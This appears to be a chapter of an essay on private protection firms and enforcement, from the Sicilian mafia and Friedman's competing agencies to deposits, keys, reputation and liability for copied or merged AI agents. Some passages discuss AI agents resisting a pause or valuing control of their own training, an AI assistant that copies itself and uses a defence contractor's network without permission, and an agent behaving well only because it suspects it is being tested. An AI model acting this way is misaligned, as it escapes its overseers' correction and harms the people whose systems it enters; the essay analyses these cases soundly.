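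### Protection as a business in Sicily

Unlike the Icelandic chieftain, who had to answer to a court, a Sicilian mafioso makes his own decisions and charges for them. The sociologist Diego Gambetta, in *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), analyses the mafia as an industry that sells private protection. After feudalism ended in Sicily early in the nineteenth century, many more people owned land and traded in its products. Neither the Bourbon kings nor the Italian state that replaced them in 1860 provided police and courts that these people trusted, so men skilled in violence sold them protection instead.

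In one of Gambetta's examples, a cattle breeder and a butcher each expect the other to cheat. They both pay a man called Peppe a percentage of the price to make sure the sale goes properly. Without his service there might be no sale. But the breeder and the butcher would stop paying him if they came to trust each other, so he gains if people in the area go on distrusting one another. He has no reason to stop a cheat from robbing someone who hasn't paid for protection, since each theft gives the neighbours a reason to pay. He may also sell his protection to the cheat.

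A public court that punishes fraud makes trade safer even for people who never use it. A private enforcer like Peppe wants only paying customers to have that benefit, and he sometimes does best when trade is dangerous for everyone else.

Customers who defy a mafioso risk damage to their property, a beating or death. The same reputation that makes his guarantee believable also lets him demand money for nothing, so it can be hard to tell protection from extortion. Friedman had raised the same problem about his axeman. Mafiosi provide some real protection, which helps explain why the mafia has lasted so long, but their customers cannot insist on it.

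Customers can't easily go to a competitor either, because each mafia "family" controls a territory. The families have mostly competed by killing. In the early 1980s a faction based in the town of Corleone murdered hundreds of rivals and took control of the whole organisation. The Italian state then seriously damaged the organisation, above all through a mass trial in Palermo that opened in 1986 and ended in more than 300 convictions. The mafia still exists but is weaker than it was.

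### When private enforcement worked

| Case | Size of group | Repeated dealing | Ease of exit | Evenness of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maghribi traders | A network across many ports | Frequent | Possible, but a trader lost his contacts | Force played little part |
| Shasta County | Small rural neighbourhoods | Constant, over many matters | Costly, since a rancher had to sell up | Fairly even, with a few large ranchers |
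| Gold camps | Dozens to thousands in a district | Brief | Easy while gold land was plentiful | Even among armed miners, uneven towards outsiders |
| Iceland | Tens of thousands, under a few dozen chieftains | Frequent | A farmer could change chieftain, until few were left | Fairly even at first, very uneven by the thirteenth century |
| Sicilian mafia | A village or city district | Frequent | Hard, because families held territories | Uneven from the start |

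The size of the group seems to have mattered least. Iceland kept its system going among tens of thousands of people, while a mafioso could dominate a single village. Frequent dealing was not enough to prevent such domination, since Sicilians dealt with the same mafioso for years. Miners in the gold camps had few repeated dealings, but they were armed and similar in strength, and for a time they could go elsewhere. Five cases cannot prove a rule, particularly because private arrangements that failed quickly have left fewer records.

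These cases suggest that it is easier to enforce contracts privately than to protect property. A trader who cheats usually wants to go on trading, so others can punish him by hiring someone else, which is easy for them and requires no weapons. A thief from outside wants nothing more from his victim, so he does not care about being shunned. Stopping him takes force, and anyone with enough force to protect property reliably also has enough to take it. In Iceland, farmers lost their bargaining power as a few chieftains outgrew the rest, and in Sicily customers had little to begin with. People who hire protectors therefore need somewhere else to go if the protector turns on them, as well as a good contract. Whether competing firms would provide that alternative is a question for theory as well as history.

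The economist Edward Stringham thinks private governance can protect property too. The political scientist James Hanley had argued that nobody had yet shown this for theft and personal violence. In Cato Unbound's *Private Enforcement of Contracts versus Property Rights*, Stringham concedes that success with sophisticated contracts does not prove success with property. But he points out that experts once thought private enforcement of such contracts was impossible too, and he gives present-day examples of private protection. American universities in high-crime cities keep their campuses safe with private guards or police, and a study of the University of Pennsylvania found that more private policing also reduced crime in the surrounding streets. Shopkeepers in San Francisco pay for a private patrol because the city's police are slow to deal with minor matters, such as a customer on drugs who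 refuses to leave.

These guards can do a good job of preventing theft, and owners who pay for them get attention that the police would not give. But they work in cities where a thief who resists them faces public police, courts and prisons. The same state can also punish the guards if they rob their clients. The critic Aaron Ross Powell similarly argues in the same exchange that much private governance would not exist without a state-like threat of force behind it. The gold camps are better evidence for Stringham, because miners there held valuable property for years without police to protect it, though the Chinese miners in Mariposa County also had no police to protect them.

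## Whether hired protectors would keep the peace, and how they would enforce against software

Some economists think people would be safer than they were in medieval Iceland or Sicily if many protection firms competed for customers in the same place. In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1995, first published in 1973), David Friedman described how such firms might deal with a theft.

### A stolen television

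Friedman comes home to find his television missing and calls his protection firm, Tannahelp. A camera the firm installed in his living room shows Joe Bock carrying the set out the door. Tannahelp asks Bock to return it and pay ten dollars for the firm's trouble. Bock denies everything, so Tannahelp tells him that six large employees will collect the set in the morning. Bock replies that his own protection firm, Dawn Defense, has to protect him if anyone breaks into his house.

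Friedman thinks the two firms would not fight. If Tannahelp sent six men and Dawn sent eight, someone might get hurt, and both firms might have to pay their staff more for dangerous work. They would then have to raise their prices, and a new competitor would take their customers. So they would go to an arbitrator. If the arbitrator found Bock innocent, Tannahelp would compensate him and Dawn. If the arbitrator found him guilty, Dawn would stand aside while Tannahelp fetched the television. Established firms would agree on their arbitrators before any dispute arose.

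Many businesses already use arbitrators. Caplan and Stringham, in *Privatizing the Adjudication of Disputes*, cite a survey of 1,000 of the largest American corporations in which 79 per cent had used arbitration in commercial disputes in the previous three years. But these companies had usually agreed to it in a contract. A thief has no contract with his victim and can only lose by going to arbitration. In Friedman's scheme this doesn't matter, because the thief's protection firm has agreed to arbitrate even if the thief has not.

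Some invented figures show why the firms would prefer an arbitrator. Suppose each firm gains 300 dollars if its client ends up with the television. An arbitrator costs each firm 50 dollars, and a fight costs each of them 2,000. Evenly matched firms each have an even chance of winning, whether they fight or go to arbitration. In the last column, Tannahelp has much better weapons, so it wins 95 per cent of fights and spends only 20 dollars on each.

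| Average result for | Arbitration | Fight between equals | Fight if Tannahelp is much stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannahelp | 100 | −1,850 | 265 |
| Dawn | 100 | −1,850 | −1,985 |

When the firms are equal, neither would fight, because even certain victory would not be worth 2,000 dollars. When Tannahelp is much stronger, it earns 165 dollars more by fighting than by going to arbitration. Dawn sees this and gives way, so there is still no battle. But Tannahelp can now take the television even if Bock bought it honestly. The high cost of fighting therefore protects property only if both sides have to pay it.

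The risk of losing customers might restrain Tannahelp. If each brings in a profit of 40 dollars a year, losing five would cost it 200 dollars a year, more than the 165 dollars it gained by force. Friedman expects customers to leave a firm that turns their front gardens into battlefields. But customers would not have that reason to leave a firm that won without a fight, and Bock's neighbours might decide they would be safer as its clients.

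In *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy* (2005), the economists Tyler Cowen and Daniel Sutter accept that one customer is probably worth much less to a protection firm than even a moderately violent confrontation would cost. They add that if conflict were always cheap, a society that relied on hired protectors would probably be quite violent. Conflict might be cheap for digital minds. Guards with recent backups would not need much extra pay for dangerous work, and a firm that found a flaw in a competitor's software could win dispute after dispute until somebody repaired it.

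### From competing firms to a state

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that competition between protection firms would end in something like a state. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he considered what happens when two firms reach different verdicts and each tries to enforce its own. If one firm always wins, the other's clients move to it. If each wins near its own base, clients either move closer to their firm or change firms, so a border forms between the two areas. If the firms are evenly matched, they agree on a common judge to avoid endless fighting. In each case almost everyone in an area ends up under a single legal system.

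Most markets do not end this way, because a car is no worse when a neighbour buys a better one. Protection against other people is worth less when those people have stronger protectors, so Nozick thought customers would not settle for the second-strongest firm. According to Powell and Stringham (2009), in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, Nozick then argued that the dominant firm could, without violating anyone's rights, forbid its competitors to operate, provided that it compensated people by protecting them.

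The economist Murray Rothbard, who wanted to abolish the state, replied in Mises Daily that battles between firms would be very expensive and would drive clients away. This is a good objection to the first two outcomes, but not to the third, in which the firms may agree on a judge without fighting. Friedman's story ends similarly. He says the result would not be a government, because the firms would have no special rights. In his account, Tannahelp would owe damages to a man it wrongly arrested, whereas an innocent man cannot sue a police officer who had reason to suspect him.

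For digital minds, a firm's base would be a data centre. The firm that guarded the building would have a great advantage in any dispute about the machines inside, so Nozick's second outcome seems likely unless clients can leave easily. Friedman imagines a world where everyone lives in a house trailer. If a French president there announces new taxes and conscription, nearly everyone has driven away by the next morning. A digital mind could leave even faster, but only if the firm that controlled the building let it send its data out.

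### Whether the firms would collude

Friedman thinks the more serious danger is that the firms will combine and make themselves a government. This might be practical if there were only two or three firms in the United States. He guesses there would be closer to 10,000, because the record of present police forces suggests that a firm protecting a million people would be far too big to be efficient. If a few firms began to act like a government, their customers could hire other firms.

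Cowen, in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, argues that having many protection firms would not help if they all depended on the same final arbitrators. Unlike a supermarket, which can serve shoppers during a price war with its rival, a protection firm is useless if other firms ignore its decisions, so each firm has to belong to a network. A network that can punish firms for defying its arbitrators can also punish a firm for cutting prices or trying to enter the market. Its members could then divide the country into exclusive territories and impose taxes. Cowen thinks that if there are too many firms to organise this, there are also too many to organise the punishment of outlaws.

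Friedman's *Law as a Private Good* (1994) had replied to an earlier version of this argument. According to Cowen, Friedman assumed that the other firms would not need to attack an outlaw firm, because it would have to settle its disputes by violence and so would lose its customers. Cowen answers that some customers might prefer a firm that promised never to hand them over for trial. But this promise would appeal most to professional thieves, who would involve the firm in far more disputes than honest customers would, just as a health insurer that attracted only the sick would face far more claims.

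Friedman also argues that honest firms could outspend a firm that protected thieves, because stolen goods are usually worth less to the thief than to the owner. If Bock can sell the television for only 100 dollars, he will pay less to keep it than Friedman will pay to get it back. This argument is weaker for digital property, because the shipping company's 400 hours of computing time are worth as much to another project as to the agent that earned them. The other project may also have more money to spend on keeping them.

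Bryan Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, gives a further reason why firms might be able to punish outlaws but not to collude. A firm protects its own staff by refusing to deal with a violent outlaw, so nobody has to make it refuse. But refusing to deal with a price-cutter means giving up a profitable deal for the benefit of the whole industry, and each firm would prefer to leave that sacrifice to others. Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, make the same distinction between cooperation that enforces itself and cooperation that does not.

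Caplan and Stringham support this claim with examples of real networks that failed to suppress competition. In nineteenth-century New England, many banks belonged to a system run by the Suffolk Bank of Boston. By their account, some members found its rules too strict and its attitude high-handed, and many of them defected to a rival when it opened in 1858. Visa and Mastercard are networks too, yet they compete with each other, and so do the banks within each network. These examples count against the idea that any network can enforce a monopoly. But the Suffolk Bank had no armed force to use against banks that left, whereas a network of protection firms would have a large one.

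Cowen and Sutter accept that collusion requires more organisation than arbitration, but think the difference is small. In their model, a client of the firm Able accuses a client of the firm Baker. Each firm would most like to press its case and have the other back down, but would rather back down than fight. This resembles the contests between hawks and doves. An arbitrator's ruling can decide which firm yields, as prior arrival does for animals that follow the owner rule. But arbitration, unlike prior arrival, requires the firms to choose arbitrators, decide which firms may join and expel those that ignore rulings.

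Firms that can do all this can also refuse to arbitrate with a newcomer, which Cowen and Sutter call Young Guns. Able might want to avoid a fight by quietly making a deal with Young Guns, as Caplan and Stringham would expect. But if Able backed down, its customers might leave for tougher firms in the network. The other members could also threaten to expel Able, and could stop employing any arbitrator who worked for outsiders. Young Guns would then have to fight in every dispute or fail its clients. Cowen and Sutter concede that the network would find it harder to fix prices, because members could secretly offer discounts.

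One of their examples is the National Collegiate Athletic Association. American colleges formed it in the early 1900s to limit violence in college football, which required common rules and a way to identify colleges that broke them. The association later used its power to limit what players could receive to tuition, room and board, and in 1952 it approved penalties for colleges that paid more. A rival association failed to break the limit. The colleges had an incentive to cheat, so by Caplan's distinction the arrangement should have been hard to sustain, but the threat of punishment was enough to sustain it.

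How likely this is depends on how much firms need the network. Caplan expects protection firms to need it less than credit card companies do. Most crime is local, so a firm in Los Angeles would rarely have to deal with one in Boston. Disputes are infrequent and varied, traditional rules already cover many of them, and firms have other work, such as guarding buildings. He admits these points are somewhat speculative.

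Most of them would not apply to firms that protected digital minds. A thief could attack an account from anywhere, so every firm might have disputes with every other. The disputes could be numerous and similar, which would make central handling cheaper. Somebody would also have to design rules for situations that no tradition covers, such as the sale of a copied mind. Friedman's 10,000 firms might not be independent either. If copies of one digital mind managed them all, the copies could probably predict one another's decisions well enough to collude without communicating.

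Firms might also agree to respect each other's clients but leave some group unprotected, such as humans or digital minds. Hostile groups have sometimes managed to share a court. Powell and Stringham describe the sixteenth-century border between England and Scotland, where an English official chose six Scottish jurors to hear English complaints and a Scottish official chose six English jurors to hear Scottish ones. A jury that favoured its own side could expect the other jury to do the same.

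That arrangement works only while each side can retaliate. *Arbitration in Anarchy* (Ferejohn, Ginsburg and Holden, 2020) points out that models of arbitration without a state usually assume strong and weak parties but don't explain how some became strong. This matters here because digital minds that started out weak could multiply or acquire better hardware, and would then have less reason to accept a human jury.

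### Hanson's compromise

Robin Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, agreed with Friedman that outlaw firms would probably lose customers even without much coordination against them. He also agreed with Caplan that firms might not depend heavily on a network. But he took seriously Cowen's worry that firms might collude, because they could gain a great deal and everyone else could suffer very badly. He thought the benefits of fully private law were not obviously large enough to justify even a small chance of such collusion.

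Hanson's solution was to treat law like other industries, most of which are private but regulated. When people argue about private schools, nobody objects that they might lead to a war of all against all, because everyone assumes that something else keeps the peace. He proposed that customers choose their enforcers, judges and laws from private suppliers, while a central government prevented the suppliers from colluding. The same government would defend the country, since the power to defeat colluding firms would also be useful against invaders.

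This answers Cowen's objection only if the government is stronger than all the firms combined, and such a government could take whatever it liked from their clients. Hanson thinks it might keep to defence and preventing collusion if the public regarded these as its only legitimate jobs. In a society with many digital minds, this would depend on whose opinion counted. The government would also need to know which firms were run by copies of the same mind, and might have to inspect the managers' code to find out.

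### Deposits and disconnection

Tannahelp's six men could carry off a television, but they would be little use against an AI agent that refused to pay a debt. The agent has no body to arrest and might be running in three countries. A protection firm would have to put pressure on the agent through its money, its machines or its need for future customers.

Stopping a theft is often easier than finding the thief. Powell and Stringham report that online payment companies detect and reject suspicious orders before processing them. This works whoever the thief is, even if it is software with many copies. But a thief who finds a way past the check can use the same method against every customer of that system until someone notices.

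A deposit works in a similar way, because the enforcer already holds the money. Before the shipping company's agent began work, the company could have paid the price of 500 hours to a third party to hold in escrow. When head office cancelled the account, an arbitrator could have ordered the third party to pay the agent for the missing 400 hours. According to Powell and Stringham, people in medieval Ireland pledged property or their own labour before a trial, so the private judges did not need force to carry out their rulings.

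The deposit has to be large enough to deter cheating. Suppose an agent can gain 100 dollars by cheating and expects an arbitrator to catch it half the time. A deposit of 150 dollars would not deter it, because it would lose only 75 on average. The deposit would have to be more than 200. Many ems could not afford this on the low wages Hanson predicts. The third party holding the deposit might also run off with the money or favour a regular customer.

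Deposits enforce contracts better than they protect property, since a stranger who breaks into an account has not paid a deposit to its owner. Companies that rent out computers could help by requiring every tenant, including AI agents, to pay a deposit that anyone the tenant harmed could claim.

The host company, which owns the machines, could also cut off an agent that defied a ruling. This is the nearest equivalent of prison for a program, but it has little effect on an agent with a copy running elsewhere. Even if nine hosts out of ten respect the ruling, the agent can move to the tenth, which may charge extra for ignoring it. Caplan's distinction suggests that such hosts would be common, because a host protects itself when it refuses a tenant who attacks its machines, but gives up rent for a stranger's benefit when it refuses a paying tenant who cheated somebody else.

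Disconnection also works badly when the host is the wrongdoer. The shipping company's agent could not ask the company to cut itself off. The penalty can also be too light or too harsh for the offence. An agent with copies elsewhere may barely notice it, while an upload with only one running copy and no backup might lose its life over an unpaid bill.

### Keys and code

Much of what an agent owned might be digital money. The owner of digital money controls it with a private key, a secret number used to sign payments. A protection firm that obtained a debtor's key could pay the creditor without the debtor's consent. It might get the key from the debtor's host, which can often read the memory of programs on its machines.

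But the debtor may have another copy of a seized key, unlike a seized television, so the protection firm has to move the money before the debtor does. An agent can also divide a key among several machines, so that no single host can hand it over. And a firm that is good at seizing keys could rob its own clients.

A thief who copies a key can sign payments exactly as the owner does, and the computers that check the signatures will accept them as valid. In Hodgson's terms, the payment system upholds possession but not property, unless the owner can appeal to someone who can reverse a payment.

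A key's safety also depends on the mathematics behind it, and someone might find a way to forge an owner's signature from only what the owner has made public. A powerful enough quantum computer could do this to the signatures that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. The United States has published newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, but the major digital currencies still rely on older methods.

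A thief who could forge signatures would not need to steal a key. Owners could move their property to safer keys if they had enough warning, but a paused digital mind could not, and might wake up to find its savings gone.

Code can also make payments automatically. A "smart contract" is a program that holds money and releases it when certain conditions are met. It usually runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep and check together. The shipping company could have locked its payment in such a program, which would have released part of it after each batch of customs records. Head office could not have cancelled the payment later, and the agent would not have needed a court to recognise it as a person.

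The program would still have to check whether the records were clean. It could count the files, but an agent might submit a thousand files full of errors. Somebody outside the program would have to judge the work, and the parties would have to trust that judge as they would an arbitrator.

The code can also contain mistakes. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In the spring of 2016 investors put in ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about 150 million dollars. They could vote on how to invest it or take their share out. When an investor withdrew, the program sent the ether first and reduced the investor's balance afterwards. In June an attacker used a second program that responded to each payment by triggering another withdrawal. The DAO had not yet reduced the attacker's balance, so it paid again. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether this way,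 worth roughly 50 million dollars.

The fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of it in words. An open letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed on this basis that the ether was lawfully his. Most people involved called the taking theft, because they judged the contract by what investors had meant it to do. A rule in the program stopped the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. In July most of the Ethereum network adopted new software that moved the ether to where the investors could reclaim it. A minority objected that nobody should rewrite the record, and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

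The investors got their money back because enough people agreed it was theirs and the delay gave them time to act. The code alone would have left it with the attacker. But the same kind of majority can also confiscate honestly earned ether, so owners on a blockchain still depend on other people's restraint. Digital minds would be in more danger than most owners if the majority did not think software could own anything.

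### Reputation and what an agent can lose

A boycott does not require the enforcer to find the agent's machines or keys. The Maghribi traders spread news about cheats by letter, but a central record would spread it faster. Truth on the Market's *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* (2025) explains a model in which each merchant knows only how others have treated him. A judge called the Law Merchant settles disputes and keeps a record of past trades. Merchants can then trade efficiently without knowing everyone else's full history.

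AI agents could check such a record before every deal with almost no effort. They could also sign their deals with a key, which would let them build a reputation without revealing who made them or where they run. A signature stops impostors from using an agent's name, but a cheat could still abandon a name with a bad reputation and start again under another. Customers would therefore have to distrust newcomers, perhaps by demanding a large deposit, which would also burden honest newcomers. If a thousand copies of an agent share a key and a good reputation, one of them can ruin that reputation for the rest by cheating.

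The law professor Wulf Kaal argues that the risk of losing a record of good work can discourage an agent from misconduct under certain conditions. One condition is that the record is reasonably safe if the agent behaves well. He makes this argument in the abstract of *Should an Intelligent Agent Have Legal Rights?*, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026).

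Suppose an agent's record is worth 1,000 dollars in future business. The agent could gain 300 dollars by cheating, with an even chance of being caught and losing the record. The expected loss is 500 dollars, so it stays honest. Suppose there is also a 40 per cent chance that someone will wrongly destroy the record whatever the agent does. The record's expected value falls to 600 dollars, and the expected loss from cheating falls to 300, the same as the gain. If wrongful destruction becomes any more likely, cheating is profitable.

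Kaal applies similar reasoning to whether an agent would let people pause it. Accepting a temporary pause can be better for the agent than resisting if it keeps its record and whatever it needs to resume. Enough of what it wants must also be able to wait, and it must stand to lose the record if caught resisting. An indefinite pause weakens the incentive and can reverse it, because the agent may never get to use its record again.

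These conditions exclude some of the agents that people have most reason to fear. A misaligned AI might value a chance to control its own training, for example, more than any amount of future business. An agent that cannot wait would resist even a short pause.

Wrongful destruction can be a mistake or a decision by somebody who benefits from it, so Kaal thinks it matters who can prevent it. The shipping company could save 400 hours of computing time by falsely reporting that its agent had done bad work. A protection firm could guard against this by keeping a copy of the agent's record outside the company's control and insisting on arbitration before anyone changed the record. But if all the protection firms shared one record, they could threaten to erase the reputation of any agent that hired Young Guns.

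## How finely law could be divided among digital minds, and whom it would bind

In Friedman's scheme, each pair of protection firms agrees on an arbitrator in advance, so the law on a stolen television could depend on which firms the owner and the thief had hired. Digital minds could divide the law much more finely, because they could read, write and argue about rules far faster than people. But they could also copy, merge and edit themselves, which would make it harder to tell who had agreed to a rule or broken it.

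### Rules for a group, a pair or a single deal

A state's law applies to everyone within its borders, whereas fine-grained private law would depend on who was dealing with whom. A group of agents might adopt one code for dealings among its members, or two agents might write a code just for each other, or even for a single transaction. Companies already do a little of this when they choose which country's law will govern a contract and who will arbitrate. Digital minds could go further and choose their own rules on accidental damage, what counts as proof, or whether a copy may testify against its original.

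The main obstacle to dividing law this finely among humans is the cost of lawyers. Suppose 1,000 agents each want a separate code with every other agent. They would need 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2, or 499,500, codes. Both parties have to read each code, which makes 999,000 readings. A human lawyer who spent an hour on each reading would need about 500 working years. An agent that needed only a second per reading could read all 999 of its codes in under 17 minutes. At a cent per reading, the 1,000 agents would pay about 10,000 dollars in total.

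Drafting and litigation would become cheaper too. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) points out that AI agents can already write legislation, interpret contracts and produce opinions like a judge's. Kolt imagines a start-up whose agents buy market data, negotiate licences and sue a supplier that fails to deliver. A human lawyer might charge the shipping company's agent more than its 400 hours were worth, but two programs could argue the case before a third in minutes.

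A program could also apply rules that are too vague for a smart contract, such as a requirement that customs records be "clean". Bostrom and Shulman call an AI built to enforce an agreement a "treaty bot". If the parties distrust each other, the less capable party could design the bot and the more capable party could inspect it, which makes it harder for the more capable party to hide a trick in it. This fails if the less capable party cannot design a good enough bot. Bostrom and Shulman are less sure that AI would help parties reach agreements than that it would help enforce them. Two agents that can draft a legal code in a second may still disagree about which of them should pay for accidents.

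### What strangers have to know

Digital minds would find it harder to divide property this finely than contracts, given Merrill and Smith's point that strangers need a short list of standard forms. In their example, one of a hundred watch owners wants to sell the right to use his watch on Mondays. He can do this by contract, but the law will not treat the Monday right as property. If it did, anyone buying any of the hundred watches would have to check that Mondays were included. If the Monday right is worth 10 dollars to the seller and the checking costs each owner 1 dollar, the seller comes out 9 dollars ahead, but the hundred owners as a group are 90 dollars worse off.

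If checking a watch costs only a cent, the hundred checks cost 1 dollar, and the Monday right is worth creating. But if a million digital minds have watches to check, the checks cost 10,000 dollars. So if digital minds multiply as fast as checking gets cheaper, the argument for a short list is as strong as before.

Merrill and Smith's *Making Coasean Property More Coasean* (2011) considers a world with no transaction costs, where the form of property would not affect how efficiently people used resources because they could always bargain their way to the best use. But transaction costs are never zero, so easier reasoning would probably lengthen the list of standard forms without making it unnecessary. Land registers similarly let the law allow more kinds of claim on land, because buyers could look up the claims.

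Suppose the 1,000 agents used their separate codes for property as well as contracts. An agent that found a block of computing time would have to identify the owner before it knew what it was allowed to do, because it might have agreed to a different rule with each of the 999 possible owners. With a standard form of ownership, a tag marking the block as taken would be enough. Humans would be worse off, because they could not read 999 codes and would have to trust an AI assistant's summary. Anything that humans and digital minds both use therefore needs rules simple enough for humans.

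A short list of standard forms restricts owners less than it seems to, because they can combine the forms. A landlord who wants to let a house "for the duration of the war" can instead grant a ten-year lease that ends early if the war does. A trust can hide even more complexity, because the trustee holds an ordinary title while the beneficiaries have elaborate claims that a passer-by never needs to know about.

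Henry Smith later described property as modular, or made up of units whose inner workings do not concern outsiders. His co-author Merrill, in *Property as Modularity*, considers this an advance on their earlier theory. A thousand copies of a digital mind could likewise share computing time under detailed rules of their own, while a single registered holder had an ordinary claim to it against everyone else.

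Much of what digital minds owned would be software and data. Written Description (2012) reports the legal scholar Christina Mulligan's argument that the reasons for keeping a short list of permitted forms of property are even stronger for intellectual property than for land. This seems plausible for software, since a program has no fence and may be on thousands of machines at once. But *The Numerus Clausus Principle, Property Customs, and the Emergence of New Property* (Chang and Smith, 2015) reports that courts in several jurisdictions have let custom create new forms. If most digital minds already used some new form of ownership, strangers would know what it meant, and a court would have less reason to reject it.

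### Costs that cheap reading does not reduce

People often learn what a vague rule means from the cases courts have decided under it. Suppose the 1,000 agents have 10,000 disputes a year. If they share one code, judges apply it in all 10,000. If the disputes are spread evenly over 499,500 codes, one for each pair of agents, each code gets one case about every fifty years. A compromise would be to form 20 groups, with one code inside each group and one between each pair of groups. That makes 210 codes, averaging about 48 cases a year each.

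Agents could make up for some of the missing cases by putting imaginary disputes to an AI judge before they signed. This would work fairly well if the same judge also decided their real disputes, but many real disputes arise from events that nobody foresaw. Kolt also warns that AI could make legal doctrine more centralised and brittle. Half a million codes would not prevent this if the same model drafted and interpreted them all, because one flaw in it could affect every code.

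Some disputes also involve more than two parties. Suppose an agent has 150 dollars and owes 100 dollars to each of three others. Each creditor has a code with the debtor that entitles it to be paid first. All three codes are clear, and everyone has read them, but the debtor cannot obey them all. There are more than 166 million possible groups of three among 1,000 agents, so writing a rule for each group would take much more work than writing a code for each pair. One rule shared by all the agents about which creditors are paid first would be simpler. Such a rule is closer to property than to contract, because one creditor's priority affects others who never agreed to it.

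Fine-grained law could also make it harder to get help from outsiders. Ben boycotted the seller who had cheated Anna because he and Anna relied on the same list of wrongs. If each of them had a separate code with the seller, Ben could read Anna's in a second, but he would have little reason to give up a purchase over a rule that did not protect him.

The customers could avoid this problem by treating the breach of any code as a wrong against everyone. Ben would then have a stake in Anna's code, since a seller who broke hers might break his. But the agents would still need a common way of judging breaches, and common rules on matters that affect strangers, such as theft.

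### Hanson's picture of law among ems

Hanson discusses how law might work among uploads in *Rules*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*. His projection assumes that brain emulation arrives before other kinds of AI can do most human work, that nobody understands brains well enough to change an upload very much, that copies cost little to make, and that governments do little to limit competition. The first assumption looks doubtful now, because AI agents are already at work while researchers have not yet mapped even a mouse's brain. But some of his ideas about law require only that someone can save and copy a mind, and operators can already do this with AI agents.

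One such idea is to use a saved copy as a witness. Suppose a court wants to know whether the shipping company's agent realised that the customs records it submitted were full of errors. If someone had saved a copy of the agent just before it submitted them, the court could start the copy and ask what it knew and intended. Hanson also suggests asking archived ems what they want done with their affairs. If an em had been erased, a court could ask a close copy instead.

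This evidence would be less reliable from an AI agent than from an em, since a restarted agent might behave well only because it guessed it was in court. The shipping company would also probably keep the archive, so it could alter the copy. Hanson thinks courts could learn more about pain, intent and lies by reading ems' minds, even at a shallow level. They could do the same with AI agents only if researchers could interpret the agents' internal activity reliably enough.

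Hanson also imagines that a police officer could make a short-lived copy of themselves, which he calls a "spur", to search someone's private data in isolation. If the spur found nothing illegal, it would end, and outsiders would learn only that it had found nothing. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar inspector that reports whether it has found a crime and then discards its memories. They suggest publishing its code so that anyone could check how it works. Such inspectors would make it easier to protect minds on private computers without exposing the owners' secrets, but criminals could also study the published code to learn what the inspector would miss.

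Hanson expects competition to select for cheating as well as honest success where enforcement is weak, which makes enforcement more important. Suppose 10 per cent of digital minds cheat and earn enough to increase their numbers by 3 per cent a week, while honest minds increase by 1 per cent. The cheats are 24 per cent of the population after a year and 46 per cent after two, even if no honest mind ever becomes a cheat. If penalties cut the cheats' growth to 1 per cent, their share stays at 10 per cent. Human cheats can prosper too, but they cannot use their profits to create more people like themselves within a week.

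Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and he thinks clans might be even better than families at forming coalitions. Em law might therefore need stronger safeguards to keep coalition politics out of legal decisions. He suggests that some current rules of evidence already have this purpose, such as the rule against judging people by statistics about the groups they belong to.

Dropping this rule for copies would mean punishing some of them for what they were inclined to do, even though they had defrauded nobody. The argument for dropping it is that copies are so alike. A court can learn little about a man's cousin from the man's fraud, but if a copy commits fraud an hour after the original was copied, the other copies would quite possibly have done the same in its place.

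### One debtor becomes ten

It may not be clear how many agents were involved in a wrong. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home's internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the models no longer exist, and nobody can work out which of the others approved the connection.

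A debt raises the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose an agent borrows $1,000 to rent servers and then splits into ten copies. All ten remember signing for the loan. Copy 4 keeps the servers, and the other nine work elsewhere.

The law could make all the copies liable. The lender could then demand the money from any of them, up to 1,000 dollars in total, and whichever copy paid could ask each of the other nine for 100 dollars. Bostrom and Shulman provide an argument for this rule. The law already holds people responsible for what they did years ago, and two copies may resemble each other more than a person resembles their younger self. The rule protects lenders, because a debtor cannot escape a debt by copying itself. But it is hard on the nine copies that have no servers, and it would be harder still on a copy that a pirate had stolen. It should not apply to copies made before the loan,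 since they never agreed to it. If copy 4 borrowed again after the split, the others should not have to repay that loan.

The law could instead make whoever holds the asset liable. Copy 4 would then owe the money, because it has the servers. A mortgage works similarly: the lender can take the house even if the borrower has sold it. This rule is fairer to the other copies, but it fails if the agent had spent the loan on electricity, because no copy would then hold anything the lender could take. It also wouldn't help the victim of a careless agent that owned nothing.

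Arbel and colleagues propose attaching debts to a registered identity called an "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation. Humans own the company and AIs run it, and it can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI manager holds a secret master key and can issue tokens that let other AIs act for the company within limits, such as spending up to 100 dollars. A bank can check a token without knowing which copy is using it. The A-corp would owe the lender 1,000 dollars however many copies ran it.

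Registration would also keep fine-grained law manageable. If each of the 1,000 agents split into ten, the number of possible pairwise codes would rise from about half a million to almost 50 million. If the codes were between registered companies, splitting the agents would not change the number of codes.

Splitting causes trouble for owners as well as debtors. If the shipping company's agent split into ten, each copy would remember earning the 400 hours. Giving each copy an equal share would reward further copying, even though it seems fair. If one of the ten made nine more copies before the division, it and its new copies would make up ten of the nineteen and get more than half of the hours. Inheritance law often avoids a similar problem by dividing an estate among branches of a family, so a branch gets no more for having more children. Digital minds could fix each copy's share at the moment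 of the split.

Skills and secrets are harder to divide, because every copy has all of them. If ten copies earn their living from a trading method that only they know, and one of them sells it, the other nine lose their income. Bostrom and Shulman think the law might have to restrict such sales, since otherwise nobody would have enough reason to invest in training a valuable mind.

### When debtors merge or change

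| Who is liable | After two agents merge | After someone edits an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy | The merged agent owes both debts | The edited agent still owes, however different it is |
| The holder of the asset | Each lender can claim what its own borrower brought, if anyone can still tell the assets apart | The debt stays with the asset |
| The registered company | Each company keeps its own debts unless the companies merge too | The company owes as before |

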